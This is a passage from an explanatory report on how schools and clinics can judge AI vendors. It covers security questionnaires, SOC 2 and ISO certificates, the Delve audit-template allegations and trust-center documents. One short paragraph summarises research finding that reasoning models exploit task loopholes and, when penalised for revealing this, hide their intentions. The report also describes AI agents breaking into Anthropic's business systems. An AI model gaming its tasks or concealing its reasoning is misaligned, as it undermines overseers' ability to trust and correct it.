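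Other buyers' forms fall somewhere between Purdue's and the old spreadsheets. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union, a nonprofit, requires vendors to tick yes, no or not applicable and indicate what evidence supports each answer. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI*, a guide for public agencies, includes some good questions about updates, such as "Can we stay on a model version or delay updates?" The answer is a fact about the product, and the buyer will find out if it is false the first time the model changes.

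### What professional readers of the forms believe

*State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, reports a survey of 154 people whose main job was to vet suppliers for large companies. About two thirds of them worked in finance. Questionnaires were the most common vetting method, used in 84% of programmes, and 12% of programmes relied on them alone. Only 34% of respondents said they believed vendors' answers, and 14% were highly confident that vendors met the security requirements.

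In the survey, 81% of programmes reported that at least three quarters of their vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions. The survey's most quoted figure, that 81% of programmes rarely require vendors to fix anything, overstates this result. A programme with 50 vendors could pass 40 of them and still insist on fixes from the other ten, so the survey doesn't show that buyers ignore problems. It does show that the forms seldom reveal any, which is arguably worse.

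RiskRecon and Cyentia suggest a more ordinary explanation than lying for so many perfect forms, which is that vendors probably are doing what the questions describe, but perhaps not well enough. If a form asks whether the vendor has a process for repairing known flaws in its software, a vendor that repairs them within two days and one that takes six months can both honestly answer yes. Premise 2 would then be true, but the buyer would still have learned almost nothing.

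A buyer may learn little from a yes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all vendors follow a certain safety practice properly, and all of them tick yes. Half of the careless vendors also tick yes, some because they are lying and some because the question is loosely worded. Then 75% of vendors tick yes, and two thirds of those follow the practice properly, so a yes raises the buyer's chance of having a good vendor from 50% to 67%. If 90% of the careless vendors tick yes, the chance rises only to 53%. A no is much more informative, since only careless vendors give that answer in this example, but in the second case only 5% of vendors give it.

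There are several reasons to treat the survey with caution:

- RiskRecon sells security ratings, which it offers as a better alternative to questionnaires.
- Many of the respondents had attended workshops run by RiskRecon's experts, so they may have been more sceptical of questionnaires than their colleagues elsewhere.
- The survey measured what people believed. Nobody compared the vendors' answers with the vendors' systems.

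More recent figures are hard to find. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, still cites 34% as the share who believe the answers. The article first appeared on the site of Vanta, which sells an alternative to questionnaires. Lee adds that buyers often treat a vendor as secure simply because it returned the form, and that each form takes the vendor 5 to 15 hours. At ten hours each, a vendor that received 100 forms a month would need about six full-time employees to answer them. Some of the money spent on their salaries could have gone to security.

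The respondents were also far better placed than a school to vet suppliers. The median company had two full-time staff working on supplier risk, each assessing about 50 vendors a year, yet 57% of respondents said a lack of staff limited what they could do. RiskRecon and Cyentia found that 62% of companies attributed their programmes to regulatory compliance and only 16% to customers' requirements. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, since a company that needs to show a regulator a completed questionnaire has less reason to care whether the answers are informative.

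### Evidence that some answers do predict incidents

The case for questionnaires is stronger in insurance. Insurers ask companies about their security before covering them against cyberattacks, and later see which ones make claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Clients that reported "hardening" their systems, which means replacing default settings with more secure ones, were five to six times less likely to have had an incident.

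The result was more modest for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It made a difference only when a company used it everywhere that mattered, including all remote logins and all administrator accounts, and even then those companies were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had an incident. So a bare yes to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" was worth little, though answers to the more detailed question were worth somewhat more.

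Evidence from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme supports the same conclusion. At its basic level, a company answers a questionnaire about five kinds of protection, and an outside assessor marks the answers. The British government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the scheme itself probably accounts for only part of that difference. The certificate is still a useful sign of carefulness for a buyer choosing between two vendors, whatever made the vendor careful. But the cause matters for market discipline, which requires the questions to change what vendors do.

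An insurance form is also more likely than a school's questionnaire to get honest answers, for two reasons. An insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the answers were false, so lying is most expensive for the companies most likely to be attacked. Insurers also learn from claims which questions predict trouble, and they can drop the useless ones. A school has neither advantage, unless it writes the vendor's answers into the contract. Both pieces of evidence also concern data security. Insurers have had far less time to build up a record of claims about chatbots that give dangerous advice to children, so there is less to check vendors' answers against.

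### Thirty-nine completed AI forms

The best evidence on how AI vendors answer questionnaires comes from local government. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a searchable registry of the completed forms.

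Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied all 39 completed FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two researchers separately scored every FactSheet on a three-point scale designed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, then resolved their differences by discussion. A score of 1 meant the vendor had disclosed little or nothing relevant, and 3 meant a substantive answer.

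Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and 10 scored 2. The low scorers wrote things like "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. In a typical answer that scored 2, a company whose tool reviews building permits said it had trained the tool on old project files from city permitting departments, but didn't name the cities.

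The answers about performance were no better. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Some of the vendors that gave numbers wrote only something like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested its product on publicly available data, so a city couldn't compare two products or repeat a test. Asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. That is useful to a city manager, but it doesn't show how many of the reports contain mistakes.

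Many vendors also struggled with the question about their responsible AI strategy. Some left it blank, gave a link that didn't work, or wrote that their processes were still in progress.

These vendors were probably better than average, because they had chosen to join a coalition for responsible AI use. A district that sends the same questions to tutoring companies in general can expect less informative answers. But Kuehnert and colleagues scored only how much the vendors disclosed. Some companies that scored 1 may test their products thoroughly without saying so, and a vendor that scored 3 may have exaggerated. The FactSheets are therefore better evidence of whether buyers get usable information than of whether vendors tell the truth.

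Some uninformative answers are closer to compliance theater than others. A blank field or "in progress" misleads nobody, so it is closer to honest but useless disclosure. A phrase such as "high accuracy", given without a figure, is more likely to make the product seem better than it is.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors gave three main reasons in the interviews. First, they saw the FactSheet as advertising. The registry is public and searchable, so customers may first see a product there, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some FactSheets read like brochures, with promises to "revolutionize government operations". The coalition didn't discourage this, because its reviews mostly checked that the form was complete, and a vendor with no test results could pass.

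Another reason for vendors' silence was public-records law. In the United States, people, including competitors, can request many of the documents that government bodies hold. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another didn't want to reveal its methods because "that's our edge." Concern about competitors explains silence about prompts and fine-tuning better than silence about results. A company that publishes its error rate reveals very little about how it built the product, although it gives rivals something to use in a sales pitch.

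Finally, many vendors couldn't answer because they had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and had never seen its training data. Pressure from a city would not have produced a good answer. Some vendors suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This would spare vendors a question they can't answer and let buyers see whose model they were getting.

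Buyers contribute to the problem too, because vendors have little reason to provide details that their customers don't read. If cities treated a missing result as a bad sign, vendors with good results would have a reason to publish them, and a vendor that stayed silent would look worse each time a rival published. But one official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how the product solved the problem. Officials often fell back on security certificates such as SOC 2, from which they can learn little about bias or errors.

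### Using the form to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works badly as a test but fairly well as a way to start a longer exchange, and they don't conclude that cities should abandon it. When one vendor answered a question about poor operating conditions by saying that results "totally depend on the use case", the city could describe its use case and ask again. Another vendor said that it controlled bias by requiring human review. An official could then ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one handles, and how often they overrule the system.

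One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but useful answers because it "felt safe" and knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not base any quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and that cities combine them with pilots, independent audits and the experience of other buyers.

This is sensible advice, but it has weaker evidence behind it than the finding that the written answers are poor. The evidence for the advice comes from interviews with participants, and the researchers volunteered in the coalition throughout the project. They didn't compare cities that followed up with cities that didn't, so nobody knows how often a second question gets a better answer, or whether a product has ever improved as a result.

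Follow-up questions also take time and some knowledge, which small buyers lack. Even universities find this hard. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar for university staff, was about using AI to help review completed forms, because a proper review can take a lot of time and expertise. A district with two IT staff could still pick the vaguest answer about children's safety and spend half an hour on the phone about it with someone at the vendor who has worked on that part of the product, rather than the salesperson.

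If vendors are vague in writing because they worry about public records, they will be most candid on a phone call when nobody is taking notes. A school district may learn on such a call that a vendor tested its AI tutor on only ten messages about suicide, but the district will have no record to show a later superintendent or to rely on if the vendor denies it.

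## What SOC 2 reports and certificates prove

A district that wants more than the vendor's word can ask for a third-party document, which for most software companies is a SOC 2 report. The accountant who signs the report's opinion can lose their licence for carelessness. This makes premise 2, that the answers are true, much more plausible. But the opinion covers only certain systems, dates and controls, and it is reliable only if the accountant did the work.

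### From payroll processors to chatbots

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for these reports, started with a narrower problem. By the early 1990s many companies had outsourced their payroll, and the accountants auditing their financial statements needed to know whether the payroll processor's figures were reliable. If 500 companies used one processor, 500 auditors might want to visit it. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one auditor examine the processor and write a report for all the others to use.

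Under SAS 70, the processor set its own control objectives, and the auditor checked whether its controls met them. The standard didn't include a list of security measures. Hosting and software companies still began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", and many customers took this as proof of good security. The AICPA replaced the standard and in 2011 introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. SOC 1 reports are still for financial auditors. SOC 2 reports cover security and related matters, and SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 that anyone may read.

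The AICPA still restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the vendor's system and services, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*. A two-person IT office may not know enough to qualify. According to the same article, accountants never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination, so a salesperson who calls a product "SOC 2 compliant" is making a claim that no accountant has signed.

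### What the accountant examines

The accountant compares the vendor's controls with the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability (whether the system is running when customers need it), processing integrity (whether it handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Only the security category is compulsory, so a company that stores children's messages can get a clean SOC 2 report even if nobody has checked it against the privacy criteria.

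The security category has 33 criteria, and several of them, including some on system access, end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", where the entity is the vendor. The accountant therefore judges whether the controls are good enough for the vendor's own objectives, including its promises to customers, so a vendor that promises little has less to meet. This reliance on the vendor's own objectives is a remnant of the AICPA's SAS 70 standard.

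Each criterion comes with "points of focus", examples of what a good control might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they meet the criterion overall. Two vendors with quite different controls can therefore both get clean opinions. A district that cares about a particular control, such as multi-factor authentication on every administrator account, has to look for that control specifically.

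SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For Type II, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. If the vendor's rule is to close a departing employee's account within one working day, the Type I accountant reads the rule and checks that it is in place. The Type II accountant also picks 25 people who left and looks up when their accounts closed. Type II is much stronger evidence, although a vendor that misses the deadline about one time in ten could still have a clean sample of 25.

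A SOC 2 report has up to five sections, and the company being examined supplies most of the text:

| Section | Who supplies it | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Accountant | Whether the opinion is clean, and for which system and dates |
| Management's assertion | Company | Very little, since it is a signed promise that the description is accurate |
| System description | Company | Which products are included and which suppliers are left out |
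| Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls, accountant writes the rest | What the accountant tested and what went wrong |
| Other information | Company | Its explanation of any faults, which the accountant hasn't tested |

When a control fails a test, the accountant records an exception. If exceptions are serious enough that the vendor misses one or more criteria, the accountant issues a qualified opinion, which means the controls were adequate except for the stated problem. If the problems are too widespread for a qualified opinion, the accountant issues an adverse one. The accountant can also decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. A report with several exceptions may still have a clean, or unqualified, opinion, so a buyer who reads only the first page won't see the exceptions.

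ISO 27001 certificates, which many vendors show alongside a SOC 2 report, give a buyer less information. A certification body audits how the company manages security risks, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The buyer typically gets a page or two with a scope statement and no test results. PowerSchool, which sells school records software, had such a certificate when intruders stole data on millions of pupils in December 2024.

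Both documents deal almost entirely with layer 1, data security and privacy. That may change a little for SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed revising the trust services criteria, with comments open until mid-January, and KPMG expects the new version to take account of AI. Separate certificates exist for AI systems.

### A clean report on the wrong product

The following extract is invented, but its details are typical. Larkfield Learning sells gradebook software, and a school district is considering buying the company's new algebra tutor.

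The SOC 2 Type II report on Larkfield Gradebook covers the system's security controls, including those for its web application and database, from 1 January to 31 March 2026. The auditor concluded that, in all material respects, the controls operated effectively throughout the period, but did not examine the cloud hosting company's controls. Test 14 checked whether Larkfield removes access within one working day of an employee's departure. In 3 of the 25 departures sampled, removal took longer (4, 9 and 31 days). Customers are responsible for removing the accounts of their own departing staff and restricting administrator rights.

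Larkfield's SOC 2 Type II report doesn't cover its AI tutor. The company's salesperson can truthfully tell the district that the report is clean, and the district may reasonably assume that it covers the product on offer. Another clue is that the report's list of excluded suppliers doesn't include a model developer. The tutor sends pupils' messages to one, so a report on the tutor would have to mention that developer, if only to exclude it.

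If the district reads the report the following February, the accountant's tests are almost eleven months old. Vendors often write a "bridge letter" to cover the gap, stating that nothing important has changed, but no accountant checks it.

Test 14 is the most informative line. Three of the 25 removals were late, which is 12%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The accountant still gave a clean opinion, presumably because other controls limited the damage. A district could ask what the person with 31 days of extra access could open.

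Under the last line, the district is responsible for some of the work. If a teacher leaves and nobody closes the account, a stranger may still read the grades even if Larkfield's controls are perfect. An office with two IT staff could easily miss that responsibility, because it usually appears deep in a long document.

Most of these checks take no expertise. Anyone can search the file for the product's name, read the dates and look for the word "exception". It takes more skill to judge whether the accountant ran the right tests, or ran them at all.

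### The vendor chooses the auditor

The vendor chooses which systems, optional categories and period a SOC 2 report covers, and it hires and pays the accountant. An accountant who finds many faults may lose the client to a more lenient one. Company financial audits have the same weakness, but SOC 2 has no equivalent of the public body that inspects the firms auditing listed companies in the United States.

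The AICPA runs a peer review programme in which other accountants examine a firm's work. Firms in the programme are reviewed once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before any reviewer has looked at its work.

Technology has made the commercial pressure worse. Dozens of companies now sell software that gathers evidence for a SOC 2 examination, for example by connecting to the client's cloud account instead of asking for screenshots. The *Journal of Accountancy* article acknowledges that this saves work. But some of these companies promise results in weeks or even hours and refer their clients to a network of accounting firms, and their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Accountants interviewed for the article describe reports that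 differ only in the client's logo, and examinations that rely too heavily on asking the client questions. These accountants work for firms that compete with the cheaper ones, so they have an interest in criticising them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper examination costs $30,000 and that a careless vendor would have to spend another $150,000 on controls to pass it. A clean report then separates careful vendors from careless ones because it meets Spence's condition, costing the careless six times as much. But if a lax firm offers a clean report to anyone for $6,000, both kinds of vendor can buy one, and the district cannot tell it from the report a careful vendor paid $30,000 for.

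Even a dedicated inspector doesn't always prevent this. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, compares the SOC 2 market with BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged over audit work behind more than 1,500 company filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they reviewed, but the firm faced minimal consequences for years. Oliver asks who is monitoring how many reports SOC 2 firms sign and how similar those reports are.

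### What happened when auditors stopped working for the audited

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants kept the existing system.

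The researchers changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff revisited some of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors don't fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard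 deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the biggest polluters.

That last result matters most for market discipline because the plants' practices improved along with the paperwork. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, the repeat visits or the bonus. The plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, which is a stronger threat than losing one school district as a customer. The 52-point gap comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, and the equivalent figure for SOC 2 is unknown because nobody routinely repeats the accountants' tests.

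A related problem is that certified companies can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, as one study of website privacy seals found. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies and charged sites a fee to display its seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sealed sites with roughly half a million others, using results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites by downloading their files and giving them fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived. About 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without it.

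Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep them out. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get, were slightly better than average. The comparison doesn't show that TRUSTe made any site worse, and about 95% of the sites it certified were fine. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and the company settled for $200,000 in 2014.

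### The Delve affair

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023 and valued by investors at $300 million, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 a former client, writing under a pseudonym, accused it of fraud in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The post drew on a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public and that linked to clients' audit reports.

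The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports for Delve's clients. According to DeepDelver, 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies. News coverage often shortened this to 493 of 494 reports being "nearly identical". The counts show only that the reports shared certain sentences, but DeepDelver also argues from side-by-side comparisons that almost everything else matched.

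The 259 Type II reports are harder to explain. In all of them, the auditor concluded that it couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from the sentence. There may really have been no incidents. If 1% of young companies had a reportable incident in any three months, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 did. But according to DeepDelver, all 259 reports also recorded that no customer had left and no key role had changed significantly. If each company had even a 5% chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none did would be less than one in 500,000.

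A template could produce this result without fraud if the leaked files were early drafts and the auditors later replaced the standard wording. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the files drafts in an email to clients. DeepDelver replies that the drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before some clients had described their systems, and that the final reports it compared had the same text as the drafts. The dispute is therefore largely about what the auditors did between draft and signature.

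Delve denies the main allegations:

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and the auditors signed them | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve's platform provided clients with a draft report |
| The reports came from one template | Shared wording is normal because the criteria are standard, and the auditors provide the templates | The reports overlapped heavily |
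| Clients could adopt minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes were templates for clients to edit | Delve supplied pre-written minutes |
| The audit firms were mostly fronts for overseas certificate sellers | The firms are established and accredited, and other platforms use them too | Clients could use auditors from Delve's network |

These answers are from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing some audit firms from its network and had stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also accused the anonymous author of buying Delve's product under false pretences and stealing data in a targeted attack. Neither the apology nor the accusation shows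 whether the auditors tested anything. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven in late May. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software.

Delve faced consequences quickly anyway. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, had removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three AI companies, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, that were moving to rival platforms. Scape, another client, told its users within a day or so, in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape's users were again relying on the vendor's word. Delve offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired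 experts try to break into a system, and acknowledged that the clients might be getting questions from their own customers' procurement teams.

The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It said it would act against members who had broken professional standards and could refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. It also changed its advice to peer reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough to find a problem. Where the risk looks high, a reviewer may compare about five files from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet the standards.

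The new advice also shows why buyers would have struggled to notice the template. Each of Delve's clients gave its customers one report, and a single copy of a template looks like an ordinary report. The similarity became visible only after a leak gave someone hundreds of reports to compare.

### How buyers treated the reports

DeepDelver's account of selling with a Delve report is useful because it is partly a confession. The company's trust page was live and fully populated before the company had done any of the work. Delve's software then answered about 70% of the questions on customers' questionnaires from the template policies, so the answers included a penetration test and backup exercises that had never happened. The company sent them to customers and kept quiet about what was false.

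That company's trust page, policies and questionnaire matched because they came from the same template. A buyer who compared them might have taken the match as confirmation, but the documents would be separate pieces of evidence only if somebody had prepared them separately.

According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test itself and the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't provide them, rushed to do the work properly, and lost several deals while the reviews dragged on. It later did the work by hand with an outside security adviser. This is one anonymous company's story, but these buyers held up sales and got the vendor to start doing some of the work by asking for specific documents that were hard to fake at short notice.

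### The case for SOC 2

Defenders of SOC 2 argue that it makes young companies build controls they would otherwise put off. A startup with eight engineers may have no list of who can open the customer database until an accountant asks for one. Companies also feel commercial pressure to get a report. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, describes a billboard campaign at New York Tech Week about a startup that doesn't have the SOC 2 report a customer has just asked for. Scytale sells help with getting the report, so the campaign is weak evidence of how many deals fail for lack of one, but it suggests that some buyers do ask.

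There is less direct evidence that the resulting controls are real, though DeepDelver's story contains a little. Even in a process that DeepDelver considers fake, employees each spent about two hours on tasks such as background checks, security training and changing laptop settings. Some of that work probably made the company a bit safer. But DeepDelver also claims that Delve marked the checks as passed for employees who had done none of them.

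Research on environmental certificates is more systematic. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that required no outside audit at the time, did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) looked at more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001, an environmental certificate that requires an outside audit, spent less time in breach of air pollution rules. Neither study assigned companies at random, and cleaner companies may be more willing to seek a certificate, though Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this. Together, the studies suggest that an outside audit can improve conduct even when the audited company pays for it.

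The other argument is cost. A penetration test can easily cost more than the district pays for the tutor, while the SOC 2 report is free to the district and takes perhaps an hour to check for scope, dates and exceptions. A district with no expert is unlikely to find a cheaper outside assessment of data security.

The value of that signature, like that of a yes on a questionnaire, depends on how many careless vendors can get one too. If half of all vendors are careful and get a clean report, and one in ten careless vendors also gets one from a lax accountant, a clean report means a 91% chance that the vendor is careful. If eight in ten careless vendors get one, the chance is only 56%. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many do. Districts can improve their odds by asking who the accountant was, whether the software company that prepared the evidence also recommended the accountant,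 and when the firm last passed a peer review. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds a question anyone can ask, which is how many clients the firm audits in a year. If a firm with four accountants signs 600 SOC 2 reports a year, each accountant has less than two working days per report.

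## What AI vendors publish, and which risks it covers

A SOC 2 report on the tutoring company contains little information about the model that generates the tutor's replies. For that, the district has to look at what the model's developer publishes, and most people would start with the developer's trust center.

### What is in a trust center

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* displays the logos of customers such as Morgan Stanley and the University of Oxford. Anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, but only customers with an account can open the SOC 2 report. The latest report covers the year to 30 June 2026 and every trust services category except processing integrity. Of those categories, processing integrity is the closest to a check on whether a system's output is right, though accountants wrote it with systems like payroll in mind rather than chatbots.

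Anthropic lists similar documents on its help site and asks customers to request copies through its portal. Google publishes certificates for its cloud and office products and requires customers to log in to get the SOC 2 report.

| Document | Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | 1 | Customers with an account | On request | Customers with an account |
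| ISO 27001 certificate | 1 | Public | On request | Public |
| Standard data terms | 1 | Public | Public | Public |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | Yes | Yes, on its trust center | Yes, for its cloud business |
| System cards or model cards | 2, 3 and 4 | Public, on other pages | Public, on other pages | Public, on other pages |

Vendors often want a confidentiality agreement before they send a SOC 2 report. The agreement protects details that could help an attacker, but it can also stop a district from showing the report to a neighbouring district, which makes a template like Delve's harder to notice.

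As with Larkfield's gradebook, the product's name matters. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products that its auditors cover, including ChatGPT for Teachers and ChatGPT for Healthcare. The algebra tutor would reach OpenAI's models through the API Platform, which is also on the list. The free version of ChatGPT isn't listed, so a teacher who signs up with a personal email address is using a product the SOC 2 report doesn't cover. Anthropic also describes its commercial and consumer products on separate pages.

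Some of the wording could mislead a hurried reader. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" the company's business products, but the badge further down the page reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment". OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that independent parties carry out "red team and adversarial assessments" of the company's infrastructure, meaning the computers the chatbot runs on. Because AI companies also use "red team" for people who try to make a model misbehave, a school might think these assessments cover what the chatbot tells children.

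Public documents about penetration tests contain even less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024), on a page titled "OpenAI", gives the dates of a five-day test in December 2023 and states that it omits any findings, so a buyer learns little more than that a test took place. Withholding the findings is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help criminals, but it means a buyer has to ask for the full report.

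OpenAI's portal links to one paper on model behavior, about catching reasoning models that exploit loopholes in their tasks. OpenAI found that punishing a model for its "bad thoughts" mostly taught it to hide its intentions. A school district that read the paper would learn that models exploit loopholes, but not how often the model behind its AI tutor does so.

Application vendors' pages tend to follow the same pattern. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to teachers, advertises its SOC 2 report and its compliance with student privacy law. Abridge, whose note-taking tool one health centre piloted, went further in a 2025 white paper, reporting that its checking software caught 97% of invented statements in a set of test notes, against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Abridge designed the test itself, and the figure doesn't show how many mistakes reach patients' records. But it is a measure of how well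 the product works, which SOC 2 reports don't include.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Trust center documents are strongest on layer 1, so an incident in that layer is a fair test of them. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, the agents took less than twelve hours to get in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

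Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion into its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that its source code, its model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intruders also saw contact and account details for some customers. The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules for this kind of research.

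A clinic deciding in September whether to buy Claude could have seen that Anthropic had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. It could also have checked StackPosture (2026), a site that tracks vendors' security documents, which in June listed no incidents for Anthropic and warned that this was no guarantee. None of this would have suggested that a flaw in a sales program could expose the clinic's contact details.

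The documents in Anthropic's trust center may well not have covered the systems that the agents reached. Anthropic describes its certificates as applying to commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Vendors usually draw the boundary of a SOC 2 report around the service they sell, which can leave out the software their own salespeople use. Lists of subprocessors have the same gap, because they cover companies that handle data for the product. It would be unfair to expect a trust center to predict the break-in itself, since Anthropic presumably didn't know about the flaws.

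The incident is also weak evidence in favour of the certificates. A clinic would worry most about patients' messages, and according to Anthropic the intruders didn't reach any customer's conversations. But nobody outside the two companies knows how hard the agents tried to reach those conversations in the time they had.

Switching to another developer might not have helped either. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called the practice of connecting outside apps to company systems a huge problem for everyone. When every vendor has the same weakness, a buyer's threat to leave loses most of its force. The clinic could still have asked how quickly the vendor would notice an intruder in software it rents from another company, which is something the standard documents don't cover. Only a past incident or a realistic drill gives good evidence for an answer, and in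 this case there was none until an outsider tried to break in.

### What the new AI certificates test

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is the certificate that looks most like an answer to a school's worries about AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes it as setting requirements for an "Artificial Intelligence Management System". This is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines inside a company. To get the certificate, a company has to:

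- write an AI policy and put named people in charge of it
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people
- decide which of the standard's controls apply, and justify leaving any out
- keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong

An auditor from a certification body then checks that the company does these things. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model has to pass. If the company's own procedures require a safety test before every release, the auditor can look for records of the tests and object if one is missing. That could be useful, because skipped steps are the most common known failure in layer 4. But the auditor doesn't judge whether the tests were any good, and the buyer sees only the certificate.

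Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* goes a little further than this, describing the company's certifications as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". The audit shows that Anthropic has a working process for managing AI, but not that the process catches the dangers it is meant to catch. Anthropic's registry page is typical of what a small buyer gets to see. It consists of a short description of the company, a definition of the standard and a date in October 2025.

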